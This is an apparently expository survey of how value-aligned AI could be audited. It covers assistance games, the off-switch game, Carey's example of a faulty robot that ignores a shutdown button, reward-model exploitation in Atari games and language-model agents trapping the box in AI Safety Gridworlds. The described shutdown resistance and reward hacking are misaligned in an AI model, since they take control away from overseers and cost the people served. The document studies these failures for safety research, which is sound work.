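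In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules for accidents in which a self-driving car cannot avoid doing harm. Awad and colleagues described them in 2018 as the only official guidance of this kind so far. One rule puts human life before animal life, in line with the Moral Machine results. Another forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the strong preference in those results for sparing the young.

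An auditor could have tested the age rule by simulating pairs of accidents that differed only in people's ages and failing any car whose choice changed. The rule was a clear reference standard, even though millions of people disagreed with it. But the commission took no clear position on whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, so an auditor would have had no standard for that choice.

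It is harder to say who could have set a convention for AI systems in general. A national parliament has authority only over its own country. A professional body such as IEEE could document the norms of different communities, but had no mandate to decide between them. International human rights law has wider support, but it mainly concerns how states treat people. It would rule out some actions by the retired man's robot, but it would not determine whether his £200 should go to his grandson or his roof.

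A public vote would have given a convention more legitimacy, but someone would still have had to choose the voters and the voting method. Philosophers have proposed using the rules that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Nobody can observe that choice, so a panel would have had to decide what those people would choose.

Just after the period ended, RAND researchers Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) used fairness audits as a model for auditing value alignment more broadly in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*. They left open which values an audit should use, and questioned the common assumption that each application has a single controlling value that researchers can discover. Even if it does, they wrote, the people with a stake in the application may not agree on it.

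They also argued that auditors should examine the whole process in which people use a system. In one of their examples, a program for identifying children at risk was more accurate than the existing method, but caseworkers overrode it more often than seemed justified. A system could therefore meet an agreed standard for values even if the decisions people made with it did not.

A convention would also have changed what a pass meant, because passing would have shown only that a robot followed the convention. Following a shared standard is much of what investors want from a company's audit, since they need companies to calculate profit in comparable ways. But people who ask whether a robot has the right values can reasonably reject the standard itself. A robot that followed the accepted norms of a slave-owning town, for example, would have passed an audit based on those norms.

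Regulators could revise a bad convention, as accountants revise their standards, and each version would still be auditable. But requiring a system to meet the current version is narrower than requiring it to have learned the right values, and the two requirements can conflict. If the convention banned theft, the ShopWorld robot would fail for stealing the trinket, even though it had inferred its demonstrators' reward function without error. Most people would welcome that result, but a regulator could ban theft by robots without requiring them to learn anyone's values.

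## Assistance games as a requirement

A regulator could have avoided choosing a set of values by regulating the relationship between a machine and its user. In an assistance game, the machine works toward the user's reward function but starts out uncertain what that function is. The rule could have been a single clause: "The system shall play an assistance game with its user." Such a rule resembles the design templates Russell hoped for in 2019, because it prescribes a kind of machine and leaves the values to the user.

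### What the definition asks of the players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by listing its parts:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, transition function and discount factor, as in an ordinary MDP, except that the next state depends on both players' actions. The human chooses actions from A_H and the robot from A_R. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions under each parameter θ. P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. In each round, both see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward.

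This list does not specify how either player must behave. A robot that makes 90 paperclips whatever the person does is still a player in the game, even though it plays badly. The clause as worded would therefore have required very little of a developer, and the regulator would also have had to specify how well the robot must play.

The obvious addition is that the robot must play optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define optimal play as a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest average reward. Finding such a pair is extremely hard in most games of this kind, because each player has to reason about everything the other has seen. The paper proves that it is easier in an assistance game. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who does not know θ. In each round, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that covers every θ, such as "make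 two staples if θ is low and two paperclips if it is high". The person then applies the rule to her own θ.

This reduction replaces the two players with a single decision-maker, who faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. By the theorem, this POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter θ. With 20 world states and 5 possible values of θ, it has 100 hidden states.

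It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. This would help an auditor, who could examine the robot's present belief instead of its whole history with the user. But the coordinator is imaginary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that their calculation treats both players as programmable, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". A product rule can't require the user to follow her half of an optimal pair, even if the developer programs the robot to follow its half.

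### A person who teaches

In the paperclips and staples example, a person who knows that the robot is learning has a reason to choose differently. Her own two items are worth little compared with the batch that the robot will make. Suppose the robot answers two staples with 90 staples, one of each with 50 of each, and two paperclips with 90 paperclips. Making two staples then earns her 92(1 − θ) in total, while making one of each earns 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better than two staples when

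51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92

By the same reasoning, making one of each is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. She therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between these two limits, about 0.446 and 0.554. A person who acted as though alone would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5.

If her θ is 0.49, she loses 0.02 on her own two items by making one of each, but in effect she teaches the robot and gains 4.1 on its batch. The robot's answers are also the best it can give to a person who chooses this way, so neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

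Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to behave like this. They also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid under 500 different reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert ones, by all three measures of error.

A robot with these fixed answers can do well or badly depending on who uses it:

| How the person chooses | Makes one of each when θ is | Robot's largest regret |
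|---|---|---|
| Teaches the robot | between 0.446 and 0.554 | about 0.1 |
| Acts as though alone | exactly 0.5 | just under 5 |
| Uses cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3 | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 10 |

The robot gives the best possible answers for all three people. Yet under a rule that limited regret to 5, it would pass with a teacher and fail with someone who used the wider cut-offs. Compliance depends on both the robot and the person, so an auditor could not certify the robot without specifying who would use it.

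The robot's best response to the same act can also depend on how it assumes the person chose. Suppose another robot can make 70 of each instead of 50, and sees the person make two staples. If it assumes that she uses the cut-off of 1/3, it estimates θ at 1/6 and makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 75. If it assumes that she acts as though alone, it estimates θ at 1/4. It then expects 90 staples to be worth only 67.5, so it makes 70 of each, which are worth 70.

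Requiring each player to respond optimally to the other would not be enough. Suppose a robot interprets its user's choices backwards, making 90 paperclips when the user makes two staples and 90 staples when the user makes two paperclips. A user who knows this and has a θ of 0.9 will make two staples. Together they earn 81.2, nearly as much as the 82.8 they would earn under the ordinary convention, and neither gains by switching alone. But a new user with the same θ, who naturally makes two paperclips, gets 90 staples, with a regret of 72. A regulator could exclude the backward convention by requiring the best possible pair of policies, but then the user's behaviour could put the developer in breach.

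### The same robot with different cooks

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this dependence matters in a simulated kitchen. A person and a robot prepare a meal together, each adding one ingredient or nothing at every step. The person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot does not know which. They earn a reward only if they complete the right meal.

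The robot starts by adding meat. A person who ignores the robot's need to learn may then add any ingredient if she wants soup, and either meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. Suppose she chooses at random among the suitable ingredients and adds bread. A robot that thought the two meals equally likely can then be only 60% sure that she wants a sandwich. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if every action that suits one goal also suits another, no such action can make an observing robot certain of the first goal, even when the person is perfectly rational.

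When the assistance game is played optimally, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing brings the sandwich no closer, but the robot can infer that she wants one because she would have added tomatoes for soup. It can infer this only if it expects her to teach it.

Malik and colleagues then ran the game with three ingredients and four recipes, varying both how the simulated person behaved and how the robot expected her to behave. A robot that expected a rational teacher succeeded 100% of the time with a rational teacher and 96% of the time with a teacher who made random errors. Its success rate fell to 74% with a rational person who did not teach, and to 36% with a non-teacher who also made random errors. An auditor who tested this robot only with good teachers would not have discovered the 36% success rate.

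A pilot study gives some evidence that people do teach. Its 12 participants cooked with a robot trained on the assistance game and with one trained on ordinary IRL. The assistance robot was clearly more successful only on the hardest task, with five recipes, but 10 of the 12 preferred it. One participant described picking ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The study only weakly supports assuming that customers in general will teach, because 10 of the participants had technical backgrounds and the experimenters told everyone which robot was designed to be taught.

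### What an auditor would have had to verify

A more practical clause would constrain only the system: "The system shall choose the actions that maximise its user's expected reward, given what it has observed." To confirm compliance, an auditor would have had to check the system's prior, its model of the user, who the user is, and what the system is actually maximising.

The prior is the set of probabilities that the robot gives to different reward functions before it observes anything, and it has to give the true one a probability above zero. Suppose market research convinces a developer that no customer has a θ above 0.4, so the robot gives no probability to anything higher. A customer with a θ of 0.8 makes two paperclips every day. If the robot allows for random mistakes, it concludes that her θ is just under 0.4 and that she makes the same mistake each time. It goes on producing 90 staples,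 which are worth 18 to her, when 90 paperclips would be worth 72. More observation doesn't correct the error. The auditor could read the range of the prior in the code, but could not tell whether it covered every customer without knowing something about their reward functions. The developer could easily widen the range to 1, but would find it much harder to include a preference that nobody thought of, such as one for coloured staples.

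The model of the user also has to be correct, and accurate predictions would not prove that it is, as in the example of the care-home resident's exercises.

The definition also assumes one person who knows θ and sees the same world as the robot. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still describes the standard game as having one human and one robot. The retired man doesn't see the same world as the robot, because he doesn't know about his leaking roof. The assumption of a single person fails for Ann, Ben and Cora, who share a robot in their care home. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a version for several people with competing objectives as an interesting extension, but did not supply one.

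Finally, the machine must actually maximise the shared reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a system to optimise a human's utility "a difficult open problem". A small change in training can stop a system from maximising the shared reward without making the product look worse. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. A standard learning method produced an assistant that built only about 2% of each house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions raised this to 3.5%. As the paper points out, an assistant trained this way is no longer solving the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it may earn more reward by preventing the person from acting and acting in their place. An auditor who compared only the finished houses would have preferred the altered version. Finding the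 change would have required access to the training code.

### The off-switch game

The main safety argument for assistance games concerns shutdown. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that is unsure of its user's reward would leave the switch enabled.

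The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting gets the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

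Suppose that an action would be worth 40 to the person if it is good and −60 if it is bad. If the robot thinks there is a 75% chance that it is good, acting at once is worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15 on average. Waiting for a rational person is worth 0.75 × 40 = 30, since she stops the bad cases. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 30 − 45e, which is still more than 15 as long as e is below 1/3. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes:

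| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a rational person | Error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| 95% | 35 | 38 | 7% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

*The Off-Switch Game* uses a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

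Δ = σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness here means how much more likely she is, on average, to allow an action when it becomes slightly more valuable. Uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait only if her decisions depend on the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to wait.

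Some robots should not wait for a person to decide whether to switch them off. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective in their game. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes the robot's willingness to defer depend on what other information it can get and on how accurate its uncertainty is. Other later work gave the person and the robot different information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that private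 information can lead even an aligned system to resist shutdown.

### When the robot's model is wrong

People most need an off switch when a developer has made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that such a mistake can also remove the robot's reason to let people switch it off.

In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, and θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The action either gains 2 or loses 50, while a safe alternative gains 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action will gain either 2 or 54, so it always takes it. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These losses lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

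A shutdown button does not help. The faulty robot expects a reward of at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the instruction to shut down. It is completely unsure whether θ is 0 or 1, and it assumes that people choose the best action more than 99% of the time. But under its reward function, neither value of θ makes shutting down the better choice, so the instruction can't change its decision.

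Carey then gave the robot a separate piece of code that forces it to shut down when the button is pressed. The person could now recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot ignored her, for an average gain of 0.9. This protection failed if the robot could take a route that avoided the button. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down made even a correct robot shut down and achieve nothing. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it expected from continuing removed its reason to resist, but it would still avoid the button for even a tiny gain.

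The theorems about deference still hold if the reward model and the prior are correct. Carey objected that an emergency switch should work when they aren't. He considered the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommended a small, rigorously verifiable shutdown module. Such a module would be easier to audit than an entire model of human preferences, though the auditor would also have to confirm that the robot has no incentive to get around it.

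*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied ordinary orders instead of shutdown. It proved that the optimal robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model can serve her better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns what she wants, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

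"Should Robots be Obedient?" (2017) simulated robots with wrong models of what people cared about. Robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to people disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features disobeyed less and still did better than the fully obedient robots. An auditor who saw a robot refuse an order could not tell from the refusal alone whether the robot had inferred its user's preferences correctly or its model left out something she cared about.

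Milli and colleagues proposed a test that does not require knowing the person's reward function. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each, computes what it would have done if it had learned only from that order. If it would often have done something else, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, the test improved the results of robots with missing features. An auditor could have run the same test in 2017. But Carey described a case in which such checks fail. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may calculate that its predictions of its user are perfect, then choose the bad action every time.

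### A standard for uncertainty and deference

The strongest case for the clause is that auditors do not need to verify all of this. By 2017, a regulator could have written a design standard based on the part of Russell's 2017 proposal that an auditor can inspect. The standard could also have required that the system never become certain about what the user wants and that it let people switch it off. Auditors could have inspected the system's probabilities and tested its off switch repeatedly without knowing what the user wants.

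The required amount of uncertainty is hard to set. Suppose the standard requires a robot to always assign at least a 5% probability to its planned action being bad. With the values in the table, a robot at that minimum would wait for a user it expected to err 5% of the time, but would bypass one it expected to err 10% of the time. The regulator would have to set the minimum according to the users' reliability and what is at stake in each decision.

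Requiring more uncertainty than necessary makes the product less useful. In simulations for *The Off-Switch Game*, robots created the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Making them less certain strengthened their incentive to wait but reduced their value, especially when they had many actions to choose from. Milli and colleagues accepted a similar loss of value because they thought robots should err on the side of obedience while their models remain unreliable, and eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

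A robot may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Carey's faulty robot would pass an inspection that checked only for uncertainty about θ, because it gives each value a probability of one half. The inspector would have to notice that the robot never considers a reversed sign. A regulator could list known errors for developers to include, but the list would omit errors the regulator had not thought of.

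The standard's deference requirement is easier to audit, but a lawnmower can pass an off-switch test without learning anything about its owner. A product could meet the whole standard and still be wrong about what its user wanted.

Later research has tried to separate deference from value learning. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes systems that provably accept correction. Compliance would be checked with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a fact about a system without revealing its details. According to *The Oversight Game*, one such design from 2025 does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. Proofs like these might have given a regulator some of what was missing in 2019. But *Core Safety Values* leaves open a problem of data coverage and generalisation, so much still depends on how well people evaluate the system.

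### From recipes to Minecraft

Before 2020, an auditor could compute optimal play only for very small games. The coordinator's method is slow because the number of possible rules for the person grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. In Malik and colleagues' two-ingredient kitchen, each player has three possible actions. With six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules for the person, and combining them with the robot's three actions gives 2,187 pairs in every round.

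The exact method took about 4 seconds with two recipes and more than six minutes with three, and it ran out of memory with four. Malik and colleagues made it faster by using the fact that the person knows θ, which lets the program work out her best response to each of the robot's plans instead of considering every rule she might follow. Their method solved six recipes in about a third of a second without losing optimality. It also allowed for people who make mistakes, if the designer could specify how their choices depend on the value of each action. Approximate versions handled up to seven ingredients. Malik and colleagues said that they were still far from solving value alignment in the real world.

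Earlier studies of assistance games had considered fewer than 20 possible goals, but by 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game had more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer the house from what the person builds. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1.

The successful program, AssistanceZero, uses one neural network to predict both the goal and the person's next actions, then searches through possible plans. With a simulated person, it built about 26% of each house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often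 removed the others.

AssistanceZero's success is good evidence that the size of assistance games was a problem partly because methods for handling it were missing. It is weaker evidence about whether a machine can learn a person's values, because the blueprint supplied an exact reference standard. AssistanceZero also learned the best response to a fixed model of a person rather than computing an optimal pair of policies, so its success depended on that model.

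Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people building houses. The two that assumed people simply pursue their reward predicted actions poorly. They also built much too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. The best models for training assistants both imitated the recordings and planned toward the goal. An auditor in 2019 who made the usual assumption of noisy rationality would probably have had a poor model of people even when they were just placing blocks.

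The researchers left language models to future work. They proposed that one language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed a written task. For a programming task, tests that the finished code must pass could serve as the judge, and an auditor could run them too. For a request such as advice about a family quarrel, the assistant would learn to satisfy the judge's reading of a description written by someone else.

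## What an auditor could have measured by the end of 2019

By the end of 2019, researchers who built value-learning systems had at least seven ways to evaluate them, and an auditor could have used the same methods. They differ mainly in who supplies the reference standard, which may be the person the system learned from, a human rater, or a researcher who wrote down the right answer in advance.

### Agreement with a person's behaviour

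In the simplest test, an auditor sets aside part of a person's recorded behaviour before the system trains on the rest. The auditor then puts the system in the held-out situations and counts how often it does what the person did. A regulator could have set a pass mark of 99%, and anyone with the records could have repeated the count.

A high score can hide a serious failure, because every decision counts equally. Suppose a driver brakes for pedestrians in 5 of 1,000 held-out moments, and a car matches her in only the other 995. It agrees with her 99.5% of the time but never brakes for a pedestrian. The test also treats a person's mistakes as right answers, so a robot that lights a smoker's cigarettes at the usual times would score well.

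Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared totals instead of single actions. Their method needs demonstrations and a list of features, such as whether the car is in a collision and which lane it is in. For each feature φ, it computes the discounted total that a policy collects on average:

μ(π) = average of (φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …)

If the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of any policy is the same weighted sum of these totals:

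V(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π)

Two policies with equal totals therefore have equal value, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ slightly, so do the values. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) tightened the original bound by showing that, when the sizes of the weights add up to 1, the difference in value can't exceed the largest gap in any one feature. The auditor doesn't need to know the weights, so it doesn't matter that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. This strong reply to the identifiability problem dates from 2004.

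Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The table shows the approximate share of time the driver and the trained system spent in each condition.

| Feature | Nice driver | System | Nasty driver | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
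| In a collision | 0% | 0.01% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 47.0% | 57.6% |

The largest gap is about 4 percentage points for the nice style and 15 for the nasty one. If a rule allowed gaps of up to 5 points, the nasty system would fail, but only because it spent too little time in the middle lane and too much in the right one. Its collision rate is within 2 points of the demonstrator's. Feature matching measures how closely a system follows its demonstrator, so a system can score well by copying bad driving.

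Abbeel and Ng could not report how well their systems scored on the true reward, because nobody had specified one for any of the driving styles. They chose among the learned policies by looking at them. Their guarantee also depends on a complete list of features, and it weakens in proportion to the part of the person's reward that the list leaves out.

The guarantee requires a lot of data too. To bring a policy within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

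m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features. For 10 features, an error of 10% of the highest possible value and 95% confidence, that is about 12,000 demonstrations. In simulated grids, a handful brought the system close to the expert's performance. An auditor could have settled for a handful, but would then have been relying on experience with grids instead of on the theorem.

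### A bound on regret without the true reward

Brown and Niekum tried to give useful guarantees from much less data. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before the robot is used, they want an upper bound on its regret, measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward function. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

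The auditor supplies the demonstrations, a model of the environment and the policy under test. A program then draws many reward functions, favouring those that make the demonstrated actions likely, and computes the policy's regret under each. With 1,000 samples, it reports the 961st smallest regret, and the auditor can be 95% confident that the policy's regret is no higher than that under at least 95% of the plausible reward functions. The program scales each reward function's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, which fixes the units of regret.

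Brown and Niekum tested their upper limit on regret in 200 random grids where they knew the true reward. The limit was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time. It exceeded the true regret by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. An earlier guarantee needed 23,146 demonstrations to get as close as the new method did with one.

They also compared three driving policies with a single safe demonstration, which changed lanes at random but avoided collisions:

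| Policy | Average collisions | Limit from feature totals | Limit from plausible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Feature totals ranked the safe policy last because it kept to one lane and the demonstrator didn't. The newer method ranked all three policies correctly, and only the safe policy would have met a pass mark of 1.

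A regulator in 2018 could have written this rule: "With 95% confidence, the system's regret shall not exceed 1 under 95% of the reward functions that plausibly explain the demonstrations." This is a better candidate for an auditable requirement than anything in the policy documents of the period, because it has a number, a procedure and a pass mark, and it doesn't require the auditor to know what the demonstrator wants.

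The method requires a correct model of how the person errs. It assumes noisy rationality, with a setting c for how reliably people choose the better action. Brown and Niekum tested it on demonstrators who acted at random 20% of the time. Settings between 1 and 10 gave accurate limits, but at 50 the limit was often too low. Earlier studies had used settings from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so an auditor who followed common practice might have passed systems that should have failed. Brown and Niekum left the choice of c for a particular person to future work.

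Errors that all go in one direction are worse, because no setting of c describes them. The retired man who spends his spare money on poker would look like someone who values poker highly. Nearly all the sampled reward functions would give poker a high value, so a robot that gambled for him would get a misleadingly low limit.

### Regret when the reward is known

Researchers could measure regret exactly if they simulated the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this in the experiment that compared teaching with expert demonstrations. The simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point of the map. The researchers drew 500 sets of weights at random and tried both kinds of demonstration on each.

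They scored the robot's estimate in three ways. The first was the robot's regret under the true reward function. The second was the difference between the distributions of paths that a noisily rational agent would take under the estimated and true reward functions, measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third was the distance between the estimated and true rewards, square by square.

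These measures correlated weakly, even though the true reward was known in every case. Their Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when measures rise and fall together, was 0.47. For three measures on a common scale, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23.

In the paperclips and staples example, the robot does best to make 90 staples if θ is below 0.444. Suppose one robot estimates θ at 0.05 when it is 0.30. Its error is 0.25, but it still makes the right choice, so its regret is zero. Another robot estimates θ at 0.42 when it is 0.46. Its error is only 0.04, but it makes staples worth 48.6 when the mixed batch would have been worth 50. A rule that limited the error in θ to 0.1 would fail the first robot and pass the second.

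All three measures agreed that teaching worked better than expert demonstrations. Researchers comparing the average performance of two methods can therefore tolerate some disagreement between measures. A regulator setting a pass mark for one product can't, because whether it passes may depend on which measure the regulator chooses. Regret is the natural choice, since it measures what the person loses, but it covers only the situations that the auditor simulates.

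A second experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from watching, and one that assumed perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same best path. Low regret in such a test shows that the learning method works for people who behave like the simulated ones, but it gives no direct evidence about what the robot has learned from a particular customer.

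### Predicting which clip a person prefers

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers, and an agent learned to earn the predicted reward. The researchers noted that this could be seen as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

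The reward model gives each clip a total reward, and the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(total₁) / (exp(total₁) + exp(total₂))

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the model gives a 73% probability that a person will prefer the first. The model also allows a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers this to 71%. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons to check the predictions. An auditor could have checked them against fresh comparisons and set a pass mark for accuracy.

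*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) provides evidence on whether that would have worked. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games, with up to 6,800 comparisons for each. In most runs, a program answered using the game's score, so the right answers were known. They measured prediction error with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes. The lowest possible loss depends on how many pairs the annotator calls equal, so even across these nine games, a single pass mark would have been unfair.

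The reward model's loss also predicted the agents' behaviour poorly. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times the minimum because the model couldn't distinguish clips that differed by a single point. But the model had learned to penalise crashes, and the agents outscored the human expert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to the minimum. Yet when the researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them, the agents found loopholes in both games, and in a third, Hero, that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

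Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in the table tennis game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they stopped collecting comparisons, because otherwise people could mark down each exploit as it appeared. Certifying a reward model on its own would therefore have been unsafe, because a developer could have trained a new agent on the certified model, and training would have led that agent into situations the auditor's clips didn't cover.

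An auditor could also have used known scores to measure how much a system had failed to learn. In Seaquest, a submarine game, an agent trained with the reward model scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for one trained on the real score. In Hero, the scores were 35,000 and 106,000. The agent with the learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent trained on the real score saw it at every step, while the other got feedback on less than 1% of its experience, but an auditor could still have set a score of this kind as a pass mark.

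Human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which mattered little in most games. But in Montezuma's Revenge the annotator also penalised deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An auditor would have had to decide whether to measure against the game's score or the annotators' answers.

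For tasks with no score, Christiano and colleagues judged success by watching the behaviour. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, and published videos as evidence. Video is adequate for a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise. It would be much harder to see from a video whether a robot was managing the retired man's money as he would want.

### A score that the agent can't see

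*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds in which the agent learns from a reward function it can see, while a second function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers really want. The worlds test for eight problems, including interfering with an off switch and exploiting errors in the reward.

In one test environment, a box is in the agent's way. The agent's visible score is 50 points for reaching a goal, minus 1 for each step. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, and the hidden score deducts another 10 points for this. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) calculates that the short route earns a visible 45 and a hidden 35, while a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable earns 43 on both.

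This comes close to a complete audit. The object, the reference standard and the procedure are in published code, so anyone can repeat the test. A pass mark of 40 would separate the two routes, but a lower one might not, because the hidden score combines safety with speed. A safe agent that took 20 steps would score 30, less than the agent that trapped the box.

Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms, and both became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores. They described the worlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in a tiny grid is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment, so a failure is more informative than a pass. Each hidden score also applies only to its own grid, and Leike and colleagues said that how to generalise the scores was mostly an open research question.

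AI Safety Gridworlds, the best-known safety test suite of the period, did not test whether a system could learn what people want, because reward learning had proved harder to express as a gridworld. The suite's designers wrote the hidden scores themselves, and acknowledged that in real applications such a score exists only implicitly, in the behaviour a designer wants.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran language models in the same test worlds, which were built for earlier systems. In the world with the box, the models averaged 32.3 on the visible score and 22.8 on the hidden one. The gap of 9.5 is nearly the whole 10-point penalty, which suggests that they almost always pushed the box into the corner.

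### Inspecting the decisions that matter most

An auditor can look at what a system does when the choice of action makes a large difference, instead of scoring the system. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to find such situations. The program takes the system's own estimate of each action's value and subtracts the average from the highest. If four actions are worth 10, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 4 and the difference is 6. If they are worth 10, 9, 9 and 8, the difference is 1 and the choice hardly matters. Situations where the difference exceeds a chosen threshold count as critical, and a person reviews a sample of them.

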